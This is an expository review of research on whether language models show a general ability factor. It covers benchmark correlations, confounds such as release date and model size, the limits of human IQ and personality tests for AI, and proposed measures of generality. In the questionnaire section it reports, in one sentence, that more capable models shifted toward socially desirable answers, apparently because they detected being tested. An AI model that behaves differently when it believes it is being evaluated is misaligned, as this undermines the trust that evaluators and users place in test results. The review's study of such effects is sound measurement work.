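Krakauer, who reviewed the human evidence on g, also collected scores for 39 language models released from 2019 to 2025. More than half of the possible scores were missing, because old models were never tested on new benchmarks and developers stop reporting results on old ones. His main analysis therefore covers 19 models and five benchmarks, which test general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science. The first component accounted for 90% of the variance in these scores.

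| Systems | Tests | Average correlation | Largest factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 game-playing programs | 245 | 0.11 | n/a |
| 29 language models | 34 | 0.56 | n/a |
| 591 language models | 12 | 0.73 | 66% |
| 156 language models | 10 | n/a | 75% |
| 19 language models | 5 | 0.87 (implied by the 90%) | 90% |

In his abstract, Krakauer reports 28 positive correlations among eight benchmarks, which is the right number of pairs (8 × 7 / 2). But in the main text he also gives 28 for a set of six, which has only 15 pairs. The five benchmarks in his main analysis have 10. The correlations among the eight ranged from 0.42 to 0.96. In the set of six, programming and a harder general knowledge test correlated at only 0.04, though some of these correlations are based on as few as five models.

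### Why 90% is less impressive than it looks

The general factor among humans tends to account for 40 to 50% of the variance, so 90% seems to mean that language models have a far stronger one. Part of the gap comes from the small number of tests. Suppose that there are k tests, that each has a variance of 1, and that every pair correlates at r. The total variance is k, and the first component is the sum of the scores divided by √k, which has a variance of 1 + (k − 1)r. Its share of the total is therefore

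share = (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

If every pair of tests correlates at 0.45, as is typical for human tests, the first principal component explains 56% of the variance with five tests and 46% with 39. A component always includes some of the variance specific to each test, and this raises its share more when there are fewer tests.

By the formula, Krakauer's 90% implies an average correlation of about 0.87, still much higher than among humans. Epoch's 50%, from many more benchmarks, implies slightly under 0.5, about the human level. Epoch also estimated many missing scores from those of similar models, which may make the data look more regular than they are. The strength of the general factor thus depends a lot on which models and benchmarks a study includes.

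### Mixing models from different years

Later language models are better than earlier ones at nearly everything. This raises the correlations even if abilities are unrelated among models of the same age. Suppose eight models have these scores (the numbers are invented):

| Released | Coding | Law |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 30 | 30 |
| 2023 | 30 | 40 |
| 2023 | 40 | 30 |
| 2023 | 40 | 40 |
| 2025 | 70 | 70 |
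| 2025 | 70 | 80 |
| 2025 | 80 | 70 |
| 2025 | 80 | 80 |

Within each year the correlation is exactly 0, so knowing a model's coding score doesn't help predict how it compares in law with others from its year. Across all eight models the correlation is 0.94. If we keep only the four models with unequal scores, coding and law are perfectly negatively correlated within each year, but the pooled correlation is still 0.88.

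Age has the same effect in a mixed group of children, which is why Spearman adjusted his schoolboys' ranks for it.

The median rank correlation between benchmarks in Epoch AI's table is 0.73, but Epoch AI warns that the correlations are affected by the range of models each benchmark covers. One benchmark, which measures the length of tasks models can complete, covers models from 2019 to 2025, and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Another covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking may well differ from those of other benchmarks.

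Epoch also sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. According to its summary, the median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks of the same kind and 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds. The detailed analysis reverses these figures, probably by mistake, and counts 15 benchmarks rather than 17. If the summary is right, a coding test predicts a mathematics test almost as well as it predicts another coding test. That could mean the two skills are closely connected, or just that newer models tend to be better at both.

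To separate these possibilities, Krakauer estimated how much each benchmark's scores rose per year and subtracted that trend. Release date accounted for 47 to 72% of the variance in scores, depending on the benchmark. The remaining differences, which show how much better or worse each model did than others of its age, still correlated at 0.71 on average, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. Removing the trend lowered the correlation more than Krakauer suggests. He compares the 0.71, which is based on five benchmarks, with a raw correlation of 0.82, but that figure matches the one for his set of eight. The raw correlation implied for the same five is 0.87.

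A correlation of 0.71 is still high, so release date can't explain the whole pattern. But a straight line can't capture everything that changed over time, and the sample has only 19 models.

### Taking out model size

Some models also have far more parameters (the numerical settings that training adjusts) than others, and bigger models usually do better. In the study by Burnell and colleagues, the comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. People have no equivalent figure to look up, so psychologists' methods don't adjust for one.

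Kearns tried to separate size from ability, using 4,395 freely available models and 19 kinds of puzzle, such as spotting sarcasm, following a series of swaps and working out dates. The smallest models had under a billion parameters and the largest over 140 billion. The average rank correlation between scores on different puzzles was 0.64. Kearns then predicted each model's scores from its size and correlated the prediction errors, to see whether models that do unusually well for their size at one puzzle also do so at others. The average correlation fell to 0.48 after this adjustment for size.

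We can see roughly why. Size accounted for 12% to 52% of the variance in scores on each puzzle. If it accounts for 30% on each of two puzzles, it contributes 0.30 to their correlation of 0.64, and controlling for size leaves a correlation of (0.64 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30), or about 0.49.

Kearns goes further and argues that the general factor in earlier studies mostly reflected the systems' size. In an ordinary factor analysis of the puzzle scores, one factor accounted for 72% of the explained variance. In Kearns's statistical model, where size affects the abilities, that factor split into factors accounting for 41%, 36% and 14%.

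This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Kearns also rescaled the scores, stretching the scale near the top and bottom so that going from 90 to 95% counts for more than going from 50 to 55%. With the new scale but without information about size, the factors came out at 41%, 37% and 14%. The new scale therefore split the dominant factor, and adding size made almost no difference to the result. The factors in these models can also correlate with each other, so finding three of them doesn't rule out an underlying general ability.

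Another of Kearns's experiments suggests that test scores reflect more than a system's size. Kearns left out one kind of puzzle at a time and tried to predict the best fifth of the scores on it. Predictions from size alone had an average squared error of 3.56. Predictions from scores on the other puzzles had an error of 1.47 using principal components and 1.16 using Kearns's model. The difference between those two methods could easily be chance, but predictions from size alone were the worst on all 19 puzzles.

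Two models with the same number of parameters can also differ greatly in how much text they trained on and how much computing power their developers used. The remaining correlation of 0.48 could come from those differences, which Kearns didn't control for.

### Did the general factor weaken after 2023?

Krakauer's title is *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, and his evidence for the fall comes from dividing the models by release date. These figures leave out the science benchmark:

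| Released | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

In his account, until early 2024 all the companies built larger models of the same design and trained them on more text, so models differed mainly in size and amount of training. Then developers began to specialise, some in reasoning models and others in code or tool use.

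That may be right, but the samples are very small. Krakauer accepts that four models on four benchmarks are too few for any statistical test, so the 64% describes only those models and benchmarks. The fall from 92% to 80% comes from comparing eight models with seven, and one unusual model could account for much of it.

A smaller spread of scores could also explain the fall in correlation. The models' average score on all five benchmarks rose from 59% in the second period to 80% in the third, and differences between models tend to shrink as scores approach the maximum. By the formula used for selected university students, halving the spread would lower a correlation of 0.90 to 0.72, almost exactly the fall that Krakauer found. He can fairly say that release dates barely vary within a six-month period, but this doesn't address the effect of the smaller spread.

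Psychologists have had the same argument about people. Hernández-Orallo recounts that Spearman found an average correlation of 0.78 in a group of low ability but 0.47 in a group of normal ability. Spearman concluded that general ability matters less among abler people, an idea that became known as his law of diminishing returns. Arthur Jensen objected that abler groups may simply vary less. When Hernández-Orallo sorted the game-playing programs by ability, he found no clear sign of the law. When he matched the abler programs with harder tasks, their correlations were, if anything, slightly higher.

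Krakauer also looked for specialisation by removing the first component and correlating the leftover scores. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24 across all ten, which he interprets as models gaining one ability at the expense of another. But removing a component that weights all the tests about equally makes each model's leftover scores add up to about zero, so a model that is above its own average on some tests has to be below it on others. With five tests, this alone produces an average correlation of about −1/(5 − 1) = −0.25, so the observed average is not evidence of a trade-off.

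Competition mathematics and advanced science still correlated at 0.59, and school arithmetic and programming at 0.53, while school arithmetic and advanced science correlated at −0.80. Some models seem relatively better at hard reasoning, and others at routine step-by-step work.

Adding the model DeepSeek V3 turned the first component by 6.4 degrees. The cosine of that angle is 0.994, so the old and new weights were nearly identical. Krakauer nonetheless emphasizes this "great rotation", as he calls it, and suggests that it changed what it means for a model to be generally intelligent.

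### One ability, or work on many?

When Google released Gemini 3, it published the model's results on 19 benchmarks. Companies want their models to do well on all of these, and this could produce a general factor in the scores without any general ability. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and a developer who improves it makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers work on each one separately because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look about the same in both worlds.

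Models that score high on the second component in Epoch's analysis are better at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer to do office work, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics than their general level would predict. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch called the component "Claudiness".

The component is only just larger than those in random data. But if it is real, it fits what people know about Anthropic's priorities. The company worked hard on coding agents, and this didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch counts this as mild evidence for the contingent world. It also cites developers' spending on specialised training data, which they would need less if improving one skill reliably improved the rest.

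There is also evidence that improvements can spread across abilities. Early language models learned only to predict ordinary web text, yet they soon overtook systems that researchers had built for particular language tasks, without anyone working on each task separately. Some improvements probably spread widely, while others affect only the tasks developers worked on.

Training data could also contribute to the correlation if some models have more of it than others. Most models learn from much the same internet text, and a developer who collects more of it usually gets more law, history and code at once. Test questions and their answers can also leak into the text, so a model that saw many of them might do better on several benchmarks without being more able.

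Epoch suggests checking whether the general component correlates with scores on a test of something unusual that developers haven't trained for. Chess may be close to such a test, since GPT-5.5 plays it much worse than GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, an older and generally weaker model. Haznitrama and colleagues gave models a picture version of Raven's matrices, a human reasoning test in which people complete a pattern of shapes. Scores correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on 11 ordinary benchmarks, but the researchers tested ten models at most, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7.

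### What one benchmark says about another

For models like those in the samples, a score on one benchmark is useful evidence about the score on another, whatever causes the correlation. With a correlation of 0.73, predicting a model's score on one test from its score on another gives errors about 68% as large as predicting without the other score. If the correlation among the newest models is 0.43, the errors will be 90% as large, so the other score will be little help in choosing between two models released in the same month.

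Several benchmarks together are a better guide to performance across tests than a single benchmark, which is the argument for using an index like Epoch's. The index's median correlation with the individual benchmarks is 0.90, though this is high partly because the index is calculated from them. Its lowest correlation is 0.46, so it is a poor guide to performance on at least one test.

These studies measured new correlations among AI systems, which differ in size, release date and developers' priorities rather than in genes and schooling. They don't show that the human correlations transfer to machines. Companies may not release models that did badly in internal tests, and the set of available models changes every few months, so a correlation measured in 2024 could be out of date by the time someone uses it.

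Most of these studies also left out specialised systems and sampled almost entirely language models meant to be good at many things. If we add two specialised systems to the eight models in the invented table, one scoring 100 in coding and 0 in law and the other the reverse, the correlation drops from 0.94 to −0.21. Real specialised systems would be harder to include because some, like the chess engine Stockfish, can't take a law exam at all. A high correlation among language models can therefore help us guess how the next language model will do, but not how a specialised system will do.

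## What do tests made for humans measure when an AI system takes them?

The correlations among language models help us compare one model with another, but people often want to compare a model with a person. One way is to give the model a test that people take, but this can go wrong, as a very simple program from 2003 shows.

### An average IQ from 960 lines of code

Sanghi and Dowe (2003), in *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests*, observe that most IQ tests use the same few types of question. Their program used keywords such as "number" and "sequence" to identify the type, then applied rules written for that type. Given the series 7, 10, 13, 16, it tried rules such as adding a fixed amount or multiplying by a fixed number until one fitted. Some questions ask for two letters that complete "wi.." and also begin "..nt". For these, the program searched a list of about 25,000 words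 for a pair such as "wise" and "sent".

That was nearly all it could do. It couldn't answer questions about pictures, directions or the odd one out, so on those Sanghi and Dowe gave it the mark that guessing would earn on average, such as a fifth of a mark when there were five options. They also retyped most of the other questions in a format it could read. Its average over 12 tests was 96, close to the human average of 100.

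| Test | Program's IQ |
|---|---|
| A.C.E. | 108 |
| Eight tests by Hans Eysenck | 95 to 112.5 (average 105.5) |
| Testedich.de | 84 |
| A test from Norway | 60 |
| I.Q. Test Labs | 59 |

The average depends heavily on the choice of tests. Eysenck's suited the program, but on the other four it averaged only 78. It did well on tests with a lot of mathematics and pattern-finding and badly on those that needed general knowledge or language. So a simple program without any general ability can get an average score on some real IQ tests, but not on all of them.

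Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, explain that this was the purpose of the program, which a student wrote in about a quarter of a semester. They were replying to the psychologist Douglas Detterman, who in 2011 challenged AI researchers to have their computers take a special set of IQ tests and doubted that anyone would accept soon.

Someone could easily have assembled a set of tests that the program failed. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo point out that choosing questions because current machines fail them just produces a CAPTCHA, the kind of puzzle websites use to block automated visitors. A task's g loading among people was no guide to whether it needed a broadly able machine. Machines of the time struggled to read distorted letters, which people do without thinking and which probably has a very low g loading, but a few hundred lines of rules were enough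 for a machine to complete series, which has a high g loading.

### Leaked questions and unlimited practice

Language models can take almost any written question, so nobody has to retype the test for them. Their scores have a different problem, called contamination, which occurs when test questions or close variants of them are in the training data. Suppose a model can answer 60% of a certain kind of question when the questions are new to it. If 30% of the questions on the test were in its training data and it remembers all of those answers, it will score

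0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 60 = 72%

Researchers can remove questions they find in the training data, but reworded versions are harder to spot. Even a test with no leaked questions may have a familiar format. The 2003 program relied on familiar formats to pass tests that were new to it.

People also do better with practice. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, cites a College Board figure of a 115-point gain on the SAT, which has a maximum score of 1,600, after 20 hours of practice. Language models train on far more practice material than a student could get through in that time. Roitblat concludes that it is absurd to give them aptitude tests at all. He is right that the practice spoils comparisons with students, but it matters less in comparisons between models with similar practice. Sühr and colleagues mention that practice can be made more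 equal by training every model further on the type of task in the test before testing it.

Training on one subject can also raise a score that people treat as general. MMLU, a widely used benchmark of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, has 1,763 questions in law and 303 in chemistry. If the final score is a simple average over all questions, a 10-point improvement in law raises it almost six times as much as a 10-point improvement in chemistry. Sühr and colleagues think it would be absurd to say that extra training in law had made a model more generally intelligent.

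### Abilities that examiners don't check

A test for people only needs to cover abilities that vary between people. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo note that ordinary IQ tests leave out some important abilities because nearly all adults have them. Some of these abilities appear in tests for young children, people with intellectual disabilities or animals.

An examiner assumes that a candidate who knows the answer to a multiple-choice question would still know it if the options came in a different order. Sühr and colleagues cite an experiment in which changing the order lowered language models' accuracy on MMLU.

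Teachers also assume they can check whether someone understands a concept by asking a few well-chosen questions. This works if people who misunderstand the concept tend to get those questions wrong. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models can answer such questions correctly without understanding the concept, so a benchmark built from these questions would be misleading.

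Someone who can do a sum in English can normally do it in any other language they speak well. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) examines whether the same questions are hard for language models in different languages. On MMLU, an average of 31.8% of the questions tested differed significantly in difficulty from their English versions, even after a correction for overall differences between the languages, and the figure for Swahili was 69%. On a set of school mathematics problems, the average was 48.3%. Across both benchmarks, a model's chance of correctly answering a question that differed in this way shifted by roughly 38 percentage points. Poor translations may account for some of these differences, and the study doesn't include people who took the test in two languages.

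The questions that are hard for a model may also differ from those that are hard for people. *Performance of ChatGPT on the Test of Understanding Graphs in Kinematics* (2023) compares ChatGPT with students on a physics test about graphs of motion. ChatGPT got some questions right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time, and its results on individual questions often differed markedly from the students'. A teacher who knew only its total score would have guessed poorly which topics it was weak on. Some of the contrast is expected, though, because repeated answers from one system will vary less than answers from many students.

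AI systems and humans can show the same pattern of scores for different reasons. In *Examining the Behavior of LLM Architectures* (2024), three language models did better in languages and humanities than in science and mathematics on Brazil's national school exam. Brazilian students do too, but the researchers doubted that the reasons were the same. They thought the models did well in languages and humanities because they were built to process text. Both studies used models that are now old.

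### Testing for measurement invariance

Researchers have also checked directly whether human tests relate to a trait in language models as they do in people, mostly with personality questionnaires. Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests. They give an example based on a questionnaire about five traits, in which people rate how far they agree with 60 statements on a scale from 1 to 5.

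One statement in the personality questionnaire, about being inventive and finding clever ways to do things, is meant to measure open-mindedness. In a sample of 470 people, it had a loading of 0.60 on that trait, so the trait accounted for 36% of the variance in their answers to it. The researchers gave the questionnaire to GPT-4 100 times, with some randomness in how it generated answers. They had to leave out 18 statements because its answers to them never varied. In a principal component analysis of the rest, the statement about inventiveness had a loading of only 0.25 on open-mindedness, so the trait accounted for about 6% of the variance. Its loading on neuroticism was almost the same, at 0.24.

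This example is weaker than it seems, because 100 runs of one model are more like one person answering 100 times than like 100 people. Patterns that hold between people don't have to hold within one person, so a human who took the questionnaire 100 times might also have failed the check. The researchers accept that treating a model as a population is disputable. But they also report that earlier experiments, in which the model answered as a range of different characters, didn't find invariance either.

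A model that ignored the content of the statements could still get average scores that suggest an ordinary personality. Questionnaires like this one include reverse-scored statements, where agreeing lowers the score. If a model chose "agree a little" every time, it would get 4 on each normal statement and 2 on each reverse-scored one, for an average of 3 if there were equal numbers of each. In one sample, human averages on the five traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66.

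*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reviews a 2023 study by Dorner and colleagues in which three models tended to agree with opposite statements, a bias of up to 1.5 points on the scale. In another study, models gave more socially desirable answers as they worked through a questionnaire, shifting by up to 1.2 standard deviations. More capable models shifted more, apparently because they were better at detecting when they were being tested. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) cites a factor analysis in which statements grouped together by whether agreement raised or lowered the score, rather than by trait.

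More recent results are mixed. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) compares people with "digital twins", language models that are given information about particular people and answer as those people would. With Gemma-4-31B-it, the questions grouped into the same five traits as they do among humans under a range of conditions. With Qwen 3.5 Plus, the researchers usually had to remove some questions first, many of them reverse-scored, and in one condition the five-trait structure didn't hold at all. Even where the structure held, it met only the configural level, which isn't enough to compare scores. The twins may have reproduced the human pattern because the information they received came from people who varied in that way.

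Tests written for models may work better. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes a study that inferred models' values from their free-form writing instead of multiple-choice answers. The results largely matched the structure that a well-known theory of human values predicts. Another study added detailed scenarios in which the model had to choose what to do, and found sensible correlations between traits.

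Nearly all of this evidence comes from questionnaires about personality or values, so it may not apply to tests of ability. A model can't answer arithmetic questions correctly by agreeing with everything. These failures are a good reason to check ability tests for invariance, but they don't show that ability tests would fail.

### A strong claim about intelligence tests

*The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (Reddy, 2025) claims that human ability tests are fundamentally incompatible with language models. The paper uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a standard account of human intelligence that puts g at the top, several broad abilities such as reasoning and factual knowledge below it, and many narrow abilities below those. Models answered questions on four of the broad abilities. Reddy scored each answer twice, first by whether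 it exactly matched the expected answer and then by whether another language model judged it correct. Across 1,800 answers, the two scores correlated at only 0.175.

Low agreement between two ways of marking a test doesn't show that the test is unsuitable for machines. If the expected answer is "Paris", exact matching gives no marks for "The capital of France is Paris", whether a machine or a person wrote it.

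The paper also contradicts itself. The abstract reports exact-match accuracy on factual knowledge as both near zero and 100%. The example about Paris gets no marks for an exact match, although the table gives every model full marks for that ability. As printed, the instructions to the judging model award 1.0 for both correct and incorrect answers, which may be a typing error. The IQ formula needs the average and spread of human scores, but the paper describes no human sample. The judging model scored GPT-5 higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash on all four abilities, yet the formula gave GPT-5 an IQ of 100 and Gemini an IQ of 121. A second formula gave Gemini an IQ of 81.

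With so many errors, the results can't support a claim about human tests in general. Human ability tests may still lack invariance for language models, but showing this would require giving the same questions to many people and many models and comparing the loadings.

### Exams and the jobs they lead to

Medicine offers the most evidence on whether exam results predict useful work. *Performance of Large Language Models on Cognitive Aptitude Testing* cites studies in which language models scored 81 to 95% on the United States medical licensing exam. GPT-4 scored about 85% on the German equivalent, which put it between the 92nd and 99th percentiles of human candidates. But such exams mainly test stored knowledge, which is what models acquire most easily from text.

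*Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (Gong, Bang and colleagues, 2025) reviews 39 medical benchmarks and describes a gap between models' performance on tests of knowledge and on tests of practice. It says that models now routinely beat people on licensing exams, but that researchers still know little about how this carries over to the clinic.

Part of the gap may come from the way exams count marks. *Large Language Model Performance on Multistep Clinical Cases* points out that exams treat questions as separate, whereas a doctor has to make a series of connected decisions about tests, diagnosis, treatment and follow-up. Suppose a model gets each decision right 90% of the time, and a case needs five of them. If its mistakes are independent, it will get the whole case right only about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). If all its mistakes fall in the same few cases, the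 figure could be as high as 90%. The exam score is the same either way, so we would need to score whole cases to find out which is closer to the truth. The same arithmetic applies to doctors, but they can often notice an early mistake when a later test result doesn't fit, and the exam doesn't measure whether a model can do that.

*How Can the Clinical Aptitude of AI Assistants Be Assayed?* (2023) argues that a good exam result doesn't prove that either a model or a person can practise safely. It notes that doctors must also take practical tests and complete years of compulsory experience. Patients can trust doctors partly because of those checks, which a model that takes only the written exam hasn't undergone.

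Tests of practical skill can mislead too. Goh and colleagues (2024) compared a language model's diagnoses with those of two groups of doctors, one of which could use the model. Roitblat points out that the researchers had spent a long time improving their instructions to the model, while the doctors wrote theirs in a few minutes. The researchers' skill at writing instructions could therefore explain some of the difference between the model alone and the doctors who used it.

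For law, the evidence is mostly anecdotal. GPT-4 passed the bar exam, which American lawyers take to qualify. Sühr and colleagues compare this with a Wyoming case in which a judge punished three lawyers for citing court cases that an AI system had invented. The bar exam doesn't need to test for this, because a person who has studied law is very unlikely to invent a case by accident. We can't tell from one incident how often models invent cases, or whether GPT-4 would have made the same mistake.

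### Putting people and models on one scale

In 2026 the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to put people and AI systems on the same scale. It used the method behind Epoch AI's index, which gives each model a single ability score and each benchmark a single difficulty score. The Lab added groups of people to the data and treated each group as a model. The groups included average people, skilled generalists (educated people outside their own field) and domain experts.

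When the researchers included all 38 benchmarks, their method rated average people as more able than the experts. This was partly because they had no results for average people on the hardest benchmarks. Average people had mostly taken tests of common sense, on which AI systems do badly, so the method rated those tests as difficult and rated people highly for passing them. Skilled generalists had mostly taken hard science tests, and they scored only 22% on one with four options per question, slightly worse than guessing. When the researchers filled in estimates for some of the missing scores, most of the expert groups moved back above average people. Their main results leave out eight benchmarks where difficulty differed too much between people and models.

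Even with better data, a single ability scale could not reproduce the results of both people and models. On such a scale, a person or model with higher ability has a higher expected score on every benchmark. But most people do almost perfectly on simple visual puzzles and little better than chance on advanced science questions, while many models do the reverse.

The researchers therefore switched to four axes. Each person or model gets four skill scores, θ₁ to θ₄, and each benchmark has a weight for each skill, a₁ to a₄. The expected score is

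g + (1 − g) × S(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

where g is the score from guessing (not the g factor), d is the benchmark's difficulty, and S is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A benchmark made of visual puzzles can now give most of its weight to one skill, and a chemistry test to another.

| Axis | Typical tasks | Best models compared with people, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract puzzles, such as the ARC tests | Probably above average people, below experts |
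| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Advanced science and mathematics questions | Above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | Long tasks on a computer, such as fixing software | About level with skilled generalists |
| Legacy QA | Older sets of general questions | Unknown, as no recent model has taken them |

The four-axis version was much better than a single axis at predicting scores that the researchers had held back. But they had results for only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark, and the method didn't produce a single answer until they added assumptions. One was that experts are at least as good as generalists on every skill, so the sensible order of the human groups was an assumption rather than a finding. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, and in those runs the best models were still below average people on fluid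 intelligence.

The models' lead in science also needs careful interpretation. On one chemistry test, experts scored 43% and the best model 81%, but the test covers many parts of the subject, and a chemist usually knows one in depth. The researchers think the result reflects breadth of recall more than the ability to do research.

The four-axis scale also gives each benchmark the same weights and difficulty whether people or models take it. This assumes measurement invariance, which the researchers don't have enough human data to test. If people solve a puzzle with spatial reasoning and a model solves it another way, the same score on the spatial reasoning axis would mean different things for people and for the model.

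### What a good exam result is still worth

Despite these doubts, a model that does well on new medical exam questions can answer questions of that kind, whatever that implies about its intelligence. That may be all a student who wants help with revision needs to know.

Newer models also tend to do better than older ones on both exams and practical tasks. Epoch AI converts a model's score on its general index into an expected score on each benchmark, whether the benchmark consists of computer tasks or exam-style questions. In the four-axis study, the best models improved over time on both long computer tasks and scientific knowledge. If a new model beats its predecessor on a licensing exam, it will probably also do somewhat better with patients' cases.

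This doesn't make it as good as a person with the same exam score. Suppose that exam scores and scores on practical cases are related as follows (the numbers are invented):

doctors: practical = 10 + 0.8 × exam

models: practical = −20 + 0.8 × exam

In a hypothetical example, doctors and AI models that improve from 80 to 90 on an exam both gain 8 points on practical cases. But at 90 on the exam, a doctor scores 82 on practical cases and a model scores only 52. A hospital could use the exam to identify which model was best at practical work, but if it used the exam to compare models with doctors, it would overestimate every model's practical score by 30 points.

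Research on image recognition suggests that systems' rankings on a test are more reliable than their scores. Sühr and colleagues describe work in which researchers rebuilt two well-known tests with new pictures. The systems' scores changed a lot, but their order stayed much the same. Later work found that rankings are stable only among systems trained on the same data. Language models from different companies meet that condition only roughly, and a person and a model don't meet it at all.

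Rankings also become less useful as scores approach the maximum. Two models that get 94% and 95% on a licensing exam could differ a great deal in how they handle a complicated patient, but with scores that high, even a much better model could score only a few points above the other.

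## Can generality be measured directly in a single system?

Someone deciding whether to rely on a new AI system wants to know how much that system can do, and correlations across other systems are only indirect evidence of this. Several researchers have proposed measures that would apply to a system even if it were the only one in existence. They disagree about what to measure, and they all have to decide which tasks count.

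### Averaging over every possible environment

In *Universal Intelligence*, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that takes actions, and an environment is anything that responds with observations and rewards, such as a game or a job. Their formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, which is at most 1. For example, if a game rewards the agent whenever it presses a different button from last time, an agent that always alternates gets the full reward and one that never switches gets nothing. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes the environment. The sum Σ runs over every environment that a computer could simulate.

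The term 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of each environment, and every extra bit in the environment's program halves it. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program about one in a million. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because they want to reward agents for preferring simple explanations. Most people, for example, continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the next.

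The chess computer Deep Blue would get a very low score. If describing chess took 1,000 bits (an invented figure), perfect play would add only about 10⁻³⁰¹ to the total, and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A simple program that records which action brought the most reward after each observation would score higher, because that method works at least a little in many simple environments. The formula therefore separates generality from skill at chess, but it also gives almost no weight to treating patients or drafting contracts.

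Nobody can calculate the score, because nobody can calculate K. To be sure that a program is the shortest one, we would have to run every shorter program and check that none gives the same result. Some never finish, and no general method can distinguish these from programs that are just slow. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) traces the difficulty to this "halting problem", and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) accepts that the definition isn't suitable for testing real agents directly. One possible fix, which *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) mentions, is to replace K with a measure that also counts a program's running time.

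The length of a program also depends on the language it is written in. Switching languages changes every length by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator, and Legg and Hutter expect this to be small for reasonable languages. But even 10 bits can change a weight by a factor of 1,024, and someone could invent a language in which one short command means "chess". *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) repeats Legg and Hutter's suggestion to choose the language by a rule, such as using the simplest possible machine.

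### Success plotted against difficulty

In 2021 Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed a measure that anyone with test results can calculate. It starts with a difficulty, h, for every task, such as the size of a maze. The researchers plot the share of tasks a system solves at each difficulty, and take two numbers from the curve. Capability, Ψ, is the area under it. Generality is 1 divided by the spread, S, where

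S = √(Ψ × (2H − Ψ))

and H is the average difficulty of the tasks the system solves, with every level of difficulty counting equally. If a system solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing harder, Ψ is 5 and H is 2.5, so the spread is 0 and generality is infinite. Failing at easy tasks and succeeding at hard ones increases the spread.

These three invented systems have the same capability:

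| Difficulty | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| 2 to 4 | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| 4 to 6 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 6 to 8 | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| 8 to 10 | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Capability (Ψ) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Average difficulty solved (H) | 2.6 | 5 | 7.4 |
| Spread (S) | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Generality (1/S) | 1 | 0.2 | 0.14 |

For system A, the area is 2 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 5, and the spread is √(5 × (5.2 − 5)) = 1. An average score would rate all three systems the same. But system B might solve number puzzles of any difficulty and no word puzzles. Its low generality would show this gap even if nobody had sorted the puzzles by subject.

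The researchers also rescaled generality to run from −1 to 1, with 0 for a system like B, whose success doesn't depend on difficulty. When 496 people solved 23 mazes, their generality averaged 0.31, and about 13% of them scored below 0 because they did worse on the easier mazes. No single factor accounted for more than about 12% of the variance in the results, yet some people were very general.

On a test of continuing a series of letters, 48 people averaged 0.45. Two programs that looked for arithmetic patterns were very capable but less general than most of the people, because they solved some hard series and failed easy ones that followed a different kind of rule. On a test of recognising objects in distorted pictures, people were more general than macaque monkeys and six neural networks. Ten rats that had to remember up to 71 smells had low generality, because the number of smells barely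 affected whether they succeeded.

Humans tended to be more general than the other animals and the AI systems, although machines were more general on one test with a simple simulated world. The AI systems were mostly specialised programs, so the comparison doesn't apply to recent language models. The researchers also looked for Spearman's law of diminishing returns and found that more capable individuals were usually no less general.

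This measure still depends on which tasks are in the test. If they were all chess problems, the chess engine Stockfish would look extremely general, because it would solve nearly all of the easy and moderately hard ones. The measure also depends on how we rate difficulty. When the researchers compared 419 programs that classify flowers, changing the difficulty scale changed which one rated as most general. If we rated tasks by how many people fail them, a machine could look less general just because it tends to fail different tasks than people do.

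### Learning something new

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given its prior knowledge and experience, rather than how much it can already do. Suppose two students reach the same standard in Portuguese, one after 100 hours and the other after 400. The first seems to be the better learner, unless that student already spoke Spanish. By this definition, a chess engine's rating is poor evidence of intelligence because its developers could have put any amount of knowledge and practice into it.

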